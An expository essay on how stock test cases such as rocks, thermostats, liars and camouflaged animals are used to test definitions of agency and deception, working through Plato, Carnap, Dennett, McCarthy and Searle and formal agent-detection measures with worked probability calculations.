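# Stock Test Cases for Definitions of Agency and Deception

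## How a test case counts for or against a definition

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Philosophers traditionally define deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Even with these definitions, people disagree over whether a thermostat has agency and whether a moth that looks like bark deceives the bird that misses it, so philosophers and scientists keep proposing stricter ones. AI researchers also have a practical reason to seek better definitions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) want a way to recognise goal-directed systems because an AI system that competently pursues a goal might be dangerous, depending on how it pursues it.

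People who propose a definition of agency or deception usually try it on a few familiar examples. Each example serves as a test case because people already expect a certain verdict and can check whether the definition gives it.

The method is old. Plato, in *Republic*, shows Socrates using it on Cephalus, a rich old man who has just remarked that the best thing about money is that it spares a good man from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates turns the remark into a definition, that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received, and then supplies a case. A friend lends out his weapons while in his right mind, goes mad, and demands them back. Nobody ought to return them, Socrates says, and a person who did would not be acting justly. Cephalus agrees, and the definition is dead. (The example still gets work: Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*,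 cite it at the start of an experiment with language models.)

A definition of this kind gives conditions that are meant to be necessary and sufficient. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it falls under the concept. Leaving truth-telling aside, Cephalus is committed to the claim that an act is just if and only if it returns what one received. An act that returns what one received but is not just is a false positive, and shows that the definition is too broad. A just act that does not return what one received is a false negative, and shows that it is too narrow. The case of the mad friend arguably provides both, since handing over his weapons returns what one received but is not just, while keeping them from him seems just but does not return what one received.

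Socrates invented the friend, but an invented case can still count against a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because someone else could have been first. A definition that is supposed to tell us what justice or agency is, and not just which things happen to have it, must be intensionally adequate, so possible cases count against it too. A further grade of adequacy requires the definition to match the term's sense, which test cases can't check. "Water is H2O" arguably holds in every possible situation, even though "water" and "H2O" differ in sense.

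### The stock cases

The examples that recur in the literature on agency and deception are these:

| Test case | Question | Verdict usually expected |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Is it an agent? | No |
| Human | Is it an agent? | Yes |
| Thermostat | Is it an agent? | Disputed |
| Evolution | Is it an agent? | Disputed |
| Liar | Does the liar deceive? | Yes |
| Honestly mistaken speaker | Does the speaker deceive? | No |
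| Camouflaged animal | Does it deceive? | Disputed |

Nearly everyone agrees on a clear case before seeing any definition, while competent people differ on a borderline one. For Kenton and colleagues, humans are perhaps the most prototypical agents, a rock isn't an agent, and thermostats are borderline. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) treats the rock, the thermostat and the robot as a standing puzzle and credits it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

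In the deception rows, somebody must believe the liar, because "deceive" is a success verb. The honestly mistaken speaker doesn't lie, at least on the traditional definition, which requires speakers to believe their own statement is false. Whether such a speaker deceives is less settled than the table suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), some philosophers allow that a person can deceive by mistake, while many others insist that deceiving is always intentional and use "mislead" for unintentional cases. People disagree about the camouflaged animal for a related reason. It has no evident intention to mislead, but the function of its colouring is to mislead, and some writers base their definitions on function. The same entry quotes one who defines even lying as behaviour whose function is to give others false information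 or deprive them of true information.

Rocks are clearly not agents, so a definition that counts them as agents has a problem that its author can't dismiss as a difference of opinion. Counting thermostats as agents isn't enough by itself to discredit a definition, because thermostats are a borderline case and a critic who insists they aren't agents is assuming the point in dispute. The borderline case still shows what the author is committed to, and a reader who finds those commitments absurd may then look for a clearer case with the same structure.

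### Replies to a wrong verdict

When a definition gets a case wrong, its author can repair the definition, accept the odd result, or argue that the critic has described the case badly.

In Plato's dialogue, Cephalus's son Polemarchus takes over the argument and repairs the definition with a line from the poet Simonides, that justice is giving each person his due. Polemarchus explains that by "due" Simonides meant what befits a person, which is good for friends and harm for enemies. This handles the case of the weapons, since returning them to a madman does him no good. Socrates then points out that people misjudge one another. By this definition, someone who mistakes bad people for friends and good people for enemies would act justly by helping the bad and harming the good. Polemarchus repairs the definition again by saying that a friend must both seem good and be good. Socrates responds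 with general principles rather than another counterexample of that kind. He argues that harming people makes them less just, and that justice can't make people unjust, so a just person harms nobody. The repaired definition handled both the madman and the false friend, but Plato still considered it false.

Repairs also differ in quality. "Pay back what you received, unless the lender has gone mad" gets the weapons case right but doesn't cover a lender who is drunk. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) discusses the same problem in mathematics, where odd solids served as counterexamples to a conjecture about polyhedra. The responses it describes include giving up the conjecture, excluding exceptions one by one, and lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample violates and adding that step to the conjecture as a condition. Lemma-incorporation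 is the most informative because it explains why the counterexample is an exception.

An odd verdict is easiest to accept when the case is borderline. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, roughly does this with the thermostat, though nobody seems willing to do it with a rock. His account of belief seems to cover the thermostat, so he grants it a few crude belief-like states, half as a joke, and argues that a person differs from it in having much richer connections to the world.

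The remaining reply is what Lakatos called "monster-barring", which means rejecting the counterexample and keeping the conjecture. This can be an evasion, but sometimes the critic has left something out. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If a heater is swapped for a cooler, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The question "Is a thermostat an agent?" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which system is meant. Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They argue that any verdict on agency presupposes a frame, a set of prior choices about where the system ends, which variables describe its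 causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. That seems right, but an author who may choose the frame after seeing the verdict can rescue almost any definition.

### Analysing a concept or replacing it

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on what the definition is for. Philosophers who analyse an existing concept, such as knowledge or freedom, offer what the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on definitions calls a descriptive definition, which is open to objection if it doesn't fit existing usage. Rudolf Carnap instead aimed to replace a more or less inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. He called this explication, and his most prominent account of it dates from 1950, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*.

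Carnap judged the replacement by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the uses one cares about. It should be exact, which for Carnap meant belonging, where possible, to a clear and precise language. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state laws or prove theorems. It should also be simple, though simplicity only decides between candidates that do well on the other three criteria. All four come in degrees, and they can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap allowed a replacement to differ from the old concept even on clear cases. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists found a concept of fish that excludes whales more useful, and Carnap saw nothing wrong with the change.

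Pluto is a more recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto had long been called a planet, but it fails the third condition. If the astronomers had been analysing the ordinary word, Pluto would have been a clear false negative. But they were explicating it, and their definition kept eight of the nine familiar planets and gave them a rule they could apply to newly discovered objects.

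Mathematics has an even clearer example. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. So ⟨1, 2⟩ is {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ is {{2}, {1, 2}}. These are different sets, as they should be, and in general two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match. The definition also implies that 1 is a member of a member of ⟨1, 2⟩, which is not part of what anyone meant by a pair. Mathematicians don't mind, because the definition always satisfies the one principle they need pairs to satisfy.

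Explicating a word may also reveal that it covers two concepts. Carnap's example was confirmation, the relation between evidence and a scientific hypothesis. Evidence E might confirm a hypothesis H in the sense that H is now likely, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or in the sense that E has made H more likely, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If the threshold is 0.5, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.30 confirms it only in the second sense, and evidence that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.90 confirms it only in the first. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that some plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of these assumptions are true of one concept and some of the other. The dispute about camouflage may also involve two concepts. Intentional deception requires an intention to cause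 a false belief, while functional deception requires only that a trait or behaviour misleads a receiver because misleading is its function. Someone who keeps both concepts can say that the moth deceives functionally but not intentionally.

A wrong verdict therefore counts more heavily against a definition in analysis than in explication. An analysis aims to fit the existing concept, so a single clear counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes it. In explication, fit is one consideration among several, so a definition may be worth adopting despite a wrong verdict if it has enough other advantages. Peter Strawson objected that philosophers who use explication "change the subject" instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that clearer questions can properly take their place. His reply is more convincing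 for some questions than for others. For example, someone who wants to know whether a friend deceived her isn't helped by learning that the friend did so according to a fruitful concept of deception.

Clear cases can still count against a definition offered as an explication. The set theorist may ignore odd facts about membership, but a single failure of the principle about identical pairs would make pairs useless. Similarly, if a definition of agency is meant to pick out systems that pursue goals, an unusual verdict on thermostats is a much smaller problem than including rocks. A definition that included rocks would fail at its purpose, even if ordinary English allowed us to call rocks agents. Researchers on agency don't always say whether they aim to explicate the concept or to capture ordinary usage. Kenton and colleagues write of the notion of agency relevant to their purposes, which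 suggests explication, but they also fault a rival definition because it may "incorrectly classify" an accidentally useful rock as an agent. That objection could be about ordinary usage or about the definition's purpose.

### Dennett's three stances

The agency cases also rely on Dennett's account of how people predict what things will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires the physical stance again.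 Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances with a chess computer. The best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict their moves from the program, let alone from the circuitry. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to make it. Whether the machine really had beliefs did not matter, since the calculation is the same if one calls them "information" instead.

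On Dennett's view, the agency cases can be roughly ordered by how much we need the intentional stance to predict their behavior. Physics is enough for a rock. An engineer can predict a thermostat using the design stance, while for everyone else "it wants the room warmer" is a handy shortcut. For people, there is no practical substitute for the intentional stance. Later definitions build on the same idea. Kenton and colleagues, for example, offer theirs as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

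Dennett argued in 1981 that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. In 1971 he had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which suggested that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's limitations. On that reading, if a thermostat is an agent for the householder but not for the engineer, a Martian able to compute every particle might find no agents on Earth. But the Martian could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

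Dennett used the lectern he was speaking from to test whether the intentional stance excludes anything. He supposed that the lectern believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett said this successful prediction counts for nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

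## Rocks and other things that achieve an outcome without pursuing it

Any object can be described as having a goal, as Dennett showed with a lectern. A rock that rolls down a hill can be described as wanting to be at the bottom. Abel and colleagues point out that one could just as well give it the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The rock is a good test case because nobody takes either description seriously, yet a definition of agency that requires only that some goal fit a system's behaviour would count the rock as an agent.

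Lightning is a harder case, because treating it as having a goal is useful. Dennett recalls an electrician who worked out how to protect an underground water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes falls for a second-best path. Dennett counts something as a believer only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and "voluminously". Lightning presumably fails the second condition, since that goal predicts little beyond where it will strike. But "voluminously" has no exact threshold, and several researchers have tried to replace it with something they can calculate.

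### A goal for every behaviour

Formal definitions usually represent a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The simplest way to find a goal for a rock is to give every outcome the same number, so that whatever the rock does is as good as any alternative. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that if an agent is anything that responds optimally to some utility function, this constant function makes every variable in a causal model an agent. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer goals from behaviour, has the same well-known problem, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

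The constant function makes no false predictions only because it makes none. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent, which must also behave differently in at least two contexts, where a context is one way the rest of the model could work. This excludes a rock that follows the same rule in every context, but it doesn't exclude the constant function itself, so a hinge that stiffens in damp climates could still pass as a non-trivial agent.

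Banning constant functions wouldn't solve the problem either, because one can also tailor a goal to predict the behaviour perfectly. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for every deterministic behaviour there is some combination of goal and believed environment for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. They attribute to the system a belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. A rational system with that belief would do exactly what this one does. A rock at the foot of a hill, for instance, can be described as believing that it could never achieve its goal if it moved.

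McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". All deterministic behaviour is optimal for something, so checking for optimality can't be used to detect agents. They doubt that such a contrived belief would ever fruitfully explain a real system, and they admit that their framework can't yet rank better explanations above worse ones.

So a definition has to restrict the goals somehow. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions that one can penalise complicated utility functions or consider only goals about things other than the system's own actions. The paper's measure allows the second option. It compares how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour with how well random guessing does. In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the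 natural logarithm of 2), one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. That seems to cover the "Cheese-Craving Stone" in Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which takes the mouse's place in the maze and can't move, so optimal and random behaviour look the same. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the theorem may cover it. A rock that does affect the outcome is harder to exclude.

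### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a competition between two kinds of explanation. An observer watches a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device explanation maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation instead names a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks an action that is best for it. (They leave out Dennett's design stance.)

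There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so the observer averages over each kind. The device mixture is

M_d = Σ w_d · d(outputs | inputs),

where d(outputs | inputs) is the probability that device d assigns to the observed outputs, and w_d is the weight the observer gave that device beforehand. The weights add up to 1. The agent mixture is

M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(outputs | inputs),

where π_u is the probability that a system pursuing goal u would have acted this way. The pursuit may be clumsy. A system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and π_u averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the observer starts with even odds between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

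P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The verdict is a probability that depends on which devices, goals and weights the observer chooses. The definition handles tailored goals by letting the observer leave them out or give them very little weight.

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to one of Dennett's examples, a falling stone. Newtonian physics directly predicts the stone's parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another, so the device explanation is better. Their contrasting example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network is also purely reactive, since it responds to the board without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

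The argument about the stone depends on the shape of its path. A stone dropped from rest takes the shortest route to the ground, so its supposed goal of reaching the ground explains everything about the fall except the timing. If the observer records the stone's direction but not its speed, the goal explains all of the observations.

### The grid-world experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested the definition on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter supplied the moves. There were four possible goals, one per balloon. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move.

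The middle columns below give the negative natural logarithm of the probability each mixture assigned to the whole trajectory. A lower number means a better prediction. If two mixtures differ by g, the one with the lower number assigned the trajectory e^g times the probability that the other did.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
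| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because that balloon is hard enough to reach that getting there by any route is good evidence of an agent. These verdicts seem right, and the definition gives them without case-by-case judgement.

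However, some of the verdicts depend on the observer's choices. The triangle that switches goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used an agent mixture that allows such switches. Without them, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the triangle counts as a device. Neither mixture predicts the random walker well, but it comes out as a device with probability 0.92 because the definition offers no third option. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone might say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered.

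### A seeker and a sliding rock

None of the trajectories belonged to a rock, but one is easy to construct. Suppose an object makes ten moves in a straight line towards the magenta balloon. Each is the only best move for that goal and a wrong move for the other three goals. All ten happen in the same context, with an empty cell ahead and the same previous move.

Take the devices first. Orseau and colleagues treat every mixture of probabilities over the four moves as equally plausible beforehand. For a single context and T moves, all in one direction, their formula reduces to 3! · T! / (T + 3)!. With T = 10 that is

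M_d = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) = 6/1716 ≈ 0.0035.

For the agents, the probability of ten best moves in a row is (1 − ε)^10, and averaging this over ε gives 1/11. The magenta goal has a weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/44. The other three goals could produce this trajectory only through ten mistakes in a row, and together they add about a millionth. So M_g ≈ 1/44 ≈ 0.0227, and

P(agent) ≈ 0.0227 / (0.0035 + 0.0227) ≈ 0.87.

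Suppose the object is instead a rock on a slope, and the balloon is at the bottom by chance. The rock makes the same ten moves in the same context, so M_d and M_g are unchanged and P(agent) is again 0.87. The calculation does not use the fact that the rock would have slid the same way if the balloon had been somewhere else.

Even behaviour as simple as moving in a straight line to a balloon favours an agent, because the agent mixture gives it a higher probability than the device mixture does. The agent mixture spreads its probability over only four goals and an error rate, whereas the device mixture spreads it over every possible blend of four moves, most of which would not produce a straight line.

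### The rock that blocks a pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that the 2018 definition by Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, and so may count as an agent a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. They contrast it with a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit. The firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A bottle cap and a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley raise much the same problem.

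They also complain that the definition can't work where few behaviours are possible, because there is nothing to compress. The formulas confirm this. After a single move that is best for one goal and wrong for the other three, M_d is 1/4. If each of the other goals also has a single best move, M_g is 1/8 + 3/24, which is also 1/4. P(agent) therefore stays at 0.5, the observer's prior.

These two complaints lead to different conclusions about the rock in the pipe. If the rock's only output is its size, the observer has one data point and learns almost nothing. The false positive appears if the observer describes the rock as staying put at each moment when it might have rolled in one of three other directions. Ten such moments, with blocking the pipe as one of four goals, give 0.87 again. So the objection succeeds only under some descriptions of what the rock does.

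Observing more straight moves makes the error worse. For T straight moves, M_g / M_d is roughly (T + 2)(T + 3) / 24, so P(agent) rises from 0.87 after ten moves to 0.95 after twenty and 0.998 after a hundred. For a rock that had been in a pipe for a year, P(agent) would be almost 1.

More varied observations can help a lot. Suppose someone puts the sliding rock back on the slope, this time below the balloon, and it slides ten more steps in the same direction, away from its supposed goal. Over all twenty moves, M_d is about 0.0006 and M_g about 0.00000000001, so P(agent) drops to about 2 in 100 million. An object that was seeking the balloon would have turned round and climbed, and its P(agent) after twenty moves would be about 0.999.

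MacDermott and colleagues' measure behaves the same way. If the cheese is always on the right, a rock that always slides right scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always goes to the cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the rock scores 0. They suggest that watching how a system responds to interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to future work.

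But the second run down the slope works only because the list of goals is short. If the observer replaces one of the balloons with the goal "be at the bottom of the slope", the rock does the best thing for that goal wherever it starts. It scores 0.95 after twenty moves, whether or not someone moved it halfway through. To show that the rock isn't pursuing the goal, the observer would have to dig a hollow partway down. The rock would stop there, while something that wanted to reach the bottom would climb out if it could. The equivalent test for the rock in the pipe is to use a wider pipe. An observer who runs these tests is doing the kind of experiment that Kenton and colleagues recommend, and is using the 2018 formula only to score the results. The definition permits such experiments but doesn't require them, and without them it doesn't distinguish an agent from a rock that happens to achieve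 a goal.

The other possible fix is a richer class of devices. Suppose the observer adds the device "always move down" with a weight of 1/100. It predicts the sliding rock's ten moves with certainty, so M_d rises to about 0.013 and P(agent) falls from 0.87 to 0.63. Longer observation now helps too. The device explanation becomes more probable than the agent explanation at the 24th move, and after a hundred moves P(agent) has fallen to 0.20.

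That is a better verdict on the rock, but a genuine balloon-seeker that made the same hundred moves would also score 0.20. The improvement also depends on which other possibilities the observer allows. If the observer included an agent that never makes mistakes and gave it some weight, P(agent) would no longer fall towards zero, and the final verdict would depend mostly on the weights.

Orseau and colleagues consider the richest class, which contains every device that a computer could simulate. Each device gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so simple devices count for more. The device explanation should score well for a rock, since the laws of motion are short. But the class also contains programs that do an agent's planning for it, so the device explanation can never score worse than the agent explanation by more than the number of bits needed to write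 such a planner. This limits how strongly any behaviour, even a person's, can count as evidence of agency.

To weaken that effect, they suggest a prior that also penalises device explanations for computing time. But then everything may look like an agent, because agent explanations are not penalised for the computation that planning requires. They therefore propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by changing a goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. This is a reasonable adjustment, but an author who adjusts the weights until rocks are classified as devices can no longer cite the rock as evidence for the definition.

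So neither fix works on its own. A rule based only on what a system did in the circumstances it happened to meet cannot distinguish between two systems that did the same thing.

### Falling as a kind of goal-directedness

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, disagree with the assumption made so far that a rock pursues nothing. They hold that a rock falling in a well is minimally goal-directed but still not an agent.

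They identify goal-directedness by two features taken from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. They explain both by a larger "field" that surrounds the goal-directed thing and guides it. Dung beetles, for example, walk away from a dung pile in a straight line by following polarised light in the sky, and they get lost when a small shield blocks their view of it. In their account, a gravitational field guides the rock. The biologist Ernst Mayr called processes like the rock's "teleomatic", meaning they reach an end through simple laws of nature.

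Babcock and McShea define agency as self-direction, which requires the guiding field and the thing it guides to be inside the same system. They compare two swimmers who move away from the shore, one carried out by a rip current and the other swimming out to escape noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer's is agential, because the wants that guide it are inside the swimmer. A rock's agency is negligible because it has no significant internal structure and controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium has some agency because it controls its own flagellum.

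This gives the expected verdict on the rock for a different reason. Babcock and McShea don't need to show that "be at the bottom" is a fake goal, so they can do without a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones. The rock in the pipe isn't a problem for them either, because nothing inside it is directing anything else, however well it fits. But the observer has to know how the system works inside, which the 2018 definition was designed to avoid.

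The view also has strange consequences. It gives hurricanes a degree of agency, because the rotating mass of air directs the eye and the eye wall within it. A bacterium following a trail of food has less agency than one wandering with no food nearby, because the food partly controls the first. The wandering bacterium eventually starves, despite its greater agency. Similarly, covering a beetle's eyes increases its agency while making its movements more aimless. Babcock and McShea accept these consequences and consider them a virtue of the theory. They say that agency, like many other biological traits, is most useful in moderation.

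Counting hurricanes as agents is perhaps tolerable, since they aren't as clear a case as rocks. Assigning more agency to a bacterium when its food is taken away is a bigger problem. If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, a bacterium that can find food is exercising it, and it is hard to see why removing the food should give the bacterium more. Removing the food makes the bacterium more independent of its surroundings. That may well be worth measuring, but a ranking that put the starving bacterium first would mislead someone who wanted to know which systems pursue goals effectively.

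## The thermostat as a borderline agent

Unlike a rock at the bottom of a hill, a thermostat acts to counter changes in its surroundings. If someone opens a window and the room cools, it turns on the heating, then turns it off once the room is warm. Describing it as "trying to keep the room at 20°" therefore predicts a fair amount of its behaviour. Yet the whole device may be a strip of metal that bends as it cools and closes a switch. The thermostat became the standard borderline case because it behaves as if it had a goal, though nothing in its mechanism suggests one.

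### From feedback to belief

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ferreira (2026) recounts in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that its founders Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow held that a system can be goal-directed simply by sensing the gap between its current state and a target state and acting to reduce it. On that account, an engineer can build a system with a purpose, and a thermostat is one. Ferreira objects that feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but not how one target rather than another comes to matter to it. That question doesn't arise for a thermostat, because it has only one target, which somebody else sets.

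John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribes beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. His example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

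McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine were that the beliefs should be consistent, that they should change sensibly in response to observation, and that the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. He preferred the smaller of two sets of beliefs that explain the same behaviour. This rules out beliefs for stones, since a stone never does anything that beliefs are needed to explain. Complexity was not one of his criteria, and he found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are much more complicated than thermostats.

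John McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat, but he found that describing his home heating system in terms of beliefs and attempts gave him a list of things to check. When his upstairs rooms got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed they were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was true. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

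The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to attribute beliefs to thermostats, as McCarthy does. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle writes that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He therefore treats the thermostat as a clear case of something without beliefs, and as a counterexample to McCarthy's theory. He says he is asserting this without argument, though he goes on to offer some considerations. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and it is hard to see what any of this would mean for a "hunk of metal on the wall". And if most machines have beliefs, a theory of belief can't tell us what distinguishes minds from everything else. Searle thinks we talk about thermostats as if they had beliefs because tools are extensions of our own purposes.

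McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He thought it was sometimes appropriate to ascribe them to thermostats, but not to telephones or light switches. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to 0 and 1, which belong in a number system even though nobody would need numbers if every collection had at most one member. McCarthy (1983) later explained that he had chosen the thermostat because one can understand it without the concept of belief.

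McCarthy's reply deals with the charge that his concept of belief would put minds everywhere. It doesn't show that the thermostat believes anything in Searle's sense, and it wasn't meant to. Searle was analysing the ordinary concept of belief, while McCarthy was replacing it with one that would be useful for describing machines. The comparison with 0 and 1 is a good reason to let the replacement cover trivial cases.

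Dennett sided mostly with McCarthy. His examples of things on which the intentional stance works include chess computers, clams and, "more modestly", the thermostat, which he says will turn off the boiler once it comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature. The thermostat is about the simplest artefact on which the strategy works, and Dennett didn't think it worked there in any interesting way. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) quotes him as saying only something with a great deal of structural and processing complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest".

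Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who agreed with Dennett on most things, wanted to replace "of any interest" with "genuinely". He proposed a unity condition, under which talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition because its movements share only a tendency to get it food. If an animal just waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, it fails the condition, because a single rule linking the chemical to the movement already covers everything it does. Bennett thinks this explains why people feel it is wrong to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats, since saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing once we have said that its switch closes below 20°.

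McCarthy's partial answer was that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, but the beliefs he ascribes to them vary less than the mechanisms do. So belief might unify thermostats as a class, even if it doesn't unify the behaviour of any one of them. But the description "it is a thermostat set to 20°" also applies across different mechanisms, without ascribing any beliefs.

### What the mouse would do if the cheese moved

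Bennett's condition depends on how varied a system's behaviour is. Kenton and colleagues' 2022 definition uses counterfactual adaptation, meaning that an agent would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

The simplest example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise.

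If the mouse chooses right, it can succeed by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left,

P(cheese | left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

So the mouse should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the move will go left.

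An ordinary causal model of this has three variables. The mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects its utility U. For each variable, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable, which describes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is p, the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose to go. The mechanism for U is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for D is the mouse's policy.

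If experimenters push the mouse to the left once, they change its position but none of the mechanisms, and the mouse has no opportunity to adapt. If they change the ice or the location of the cheese over many trials, they change a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and respond. The definition concerns the second kind of change.

| p (ends up where it chose) | q (cheese on right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
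|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
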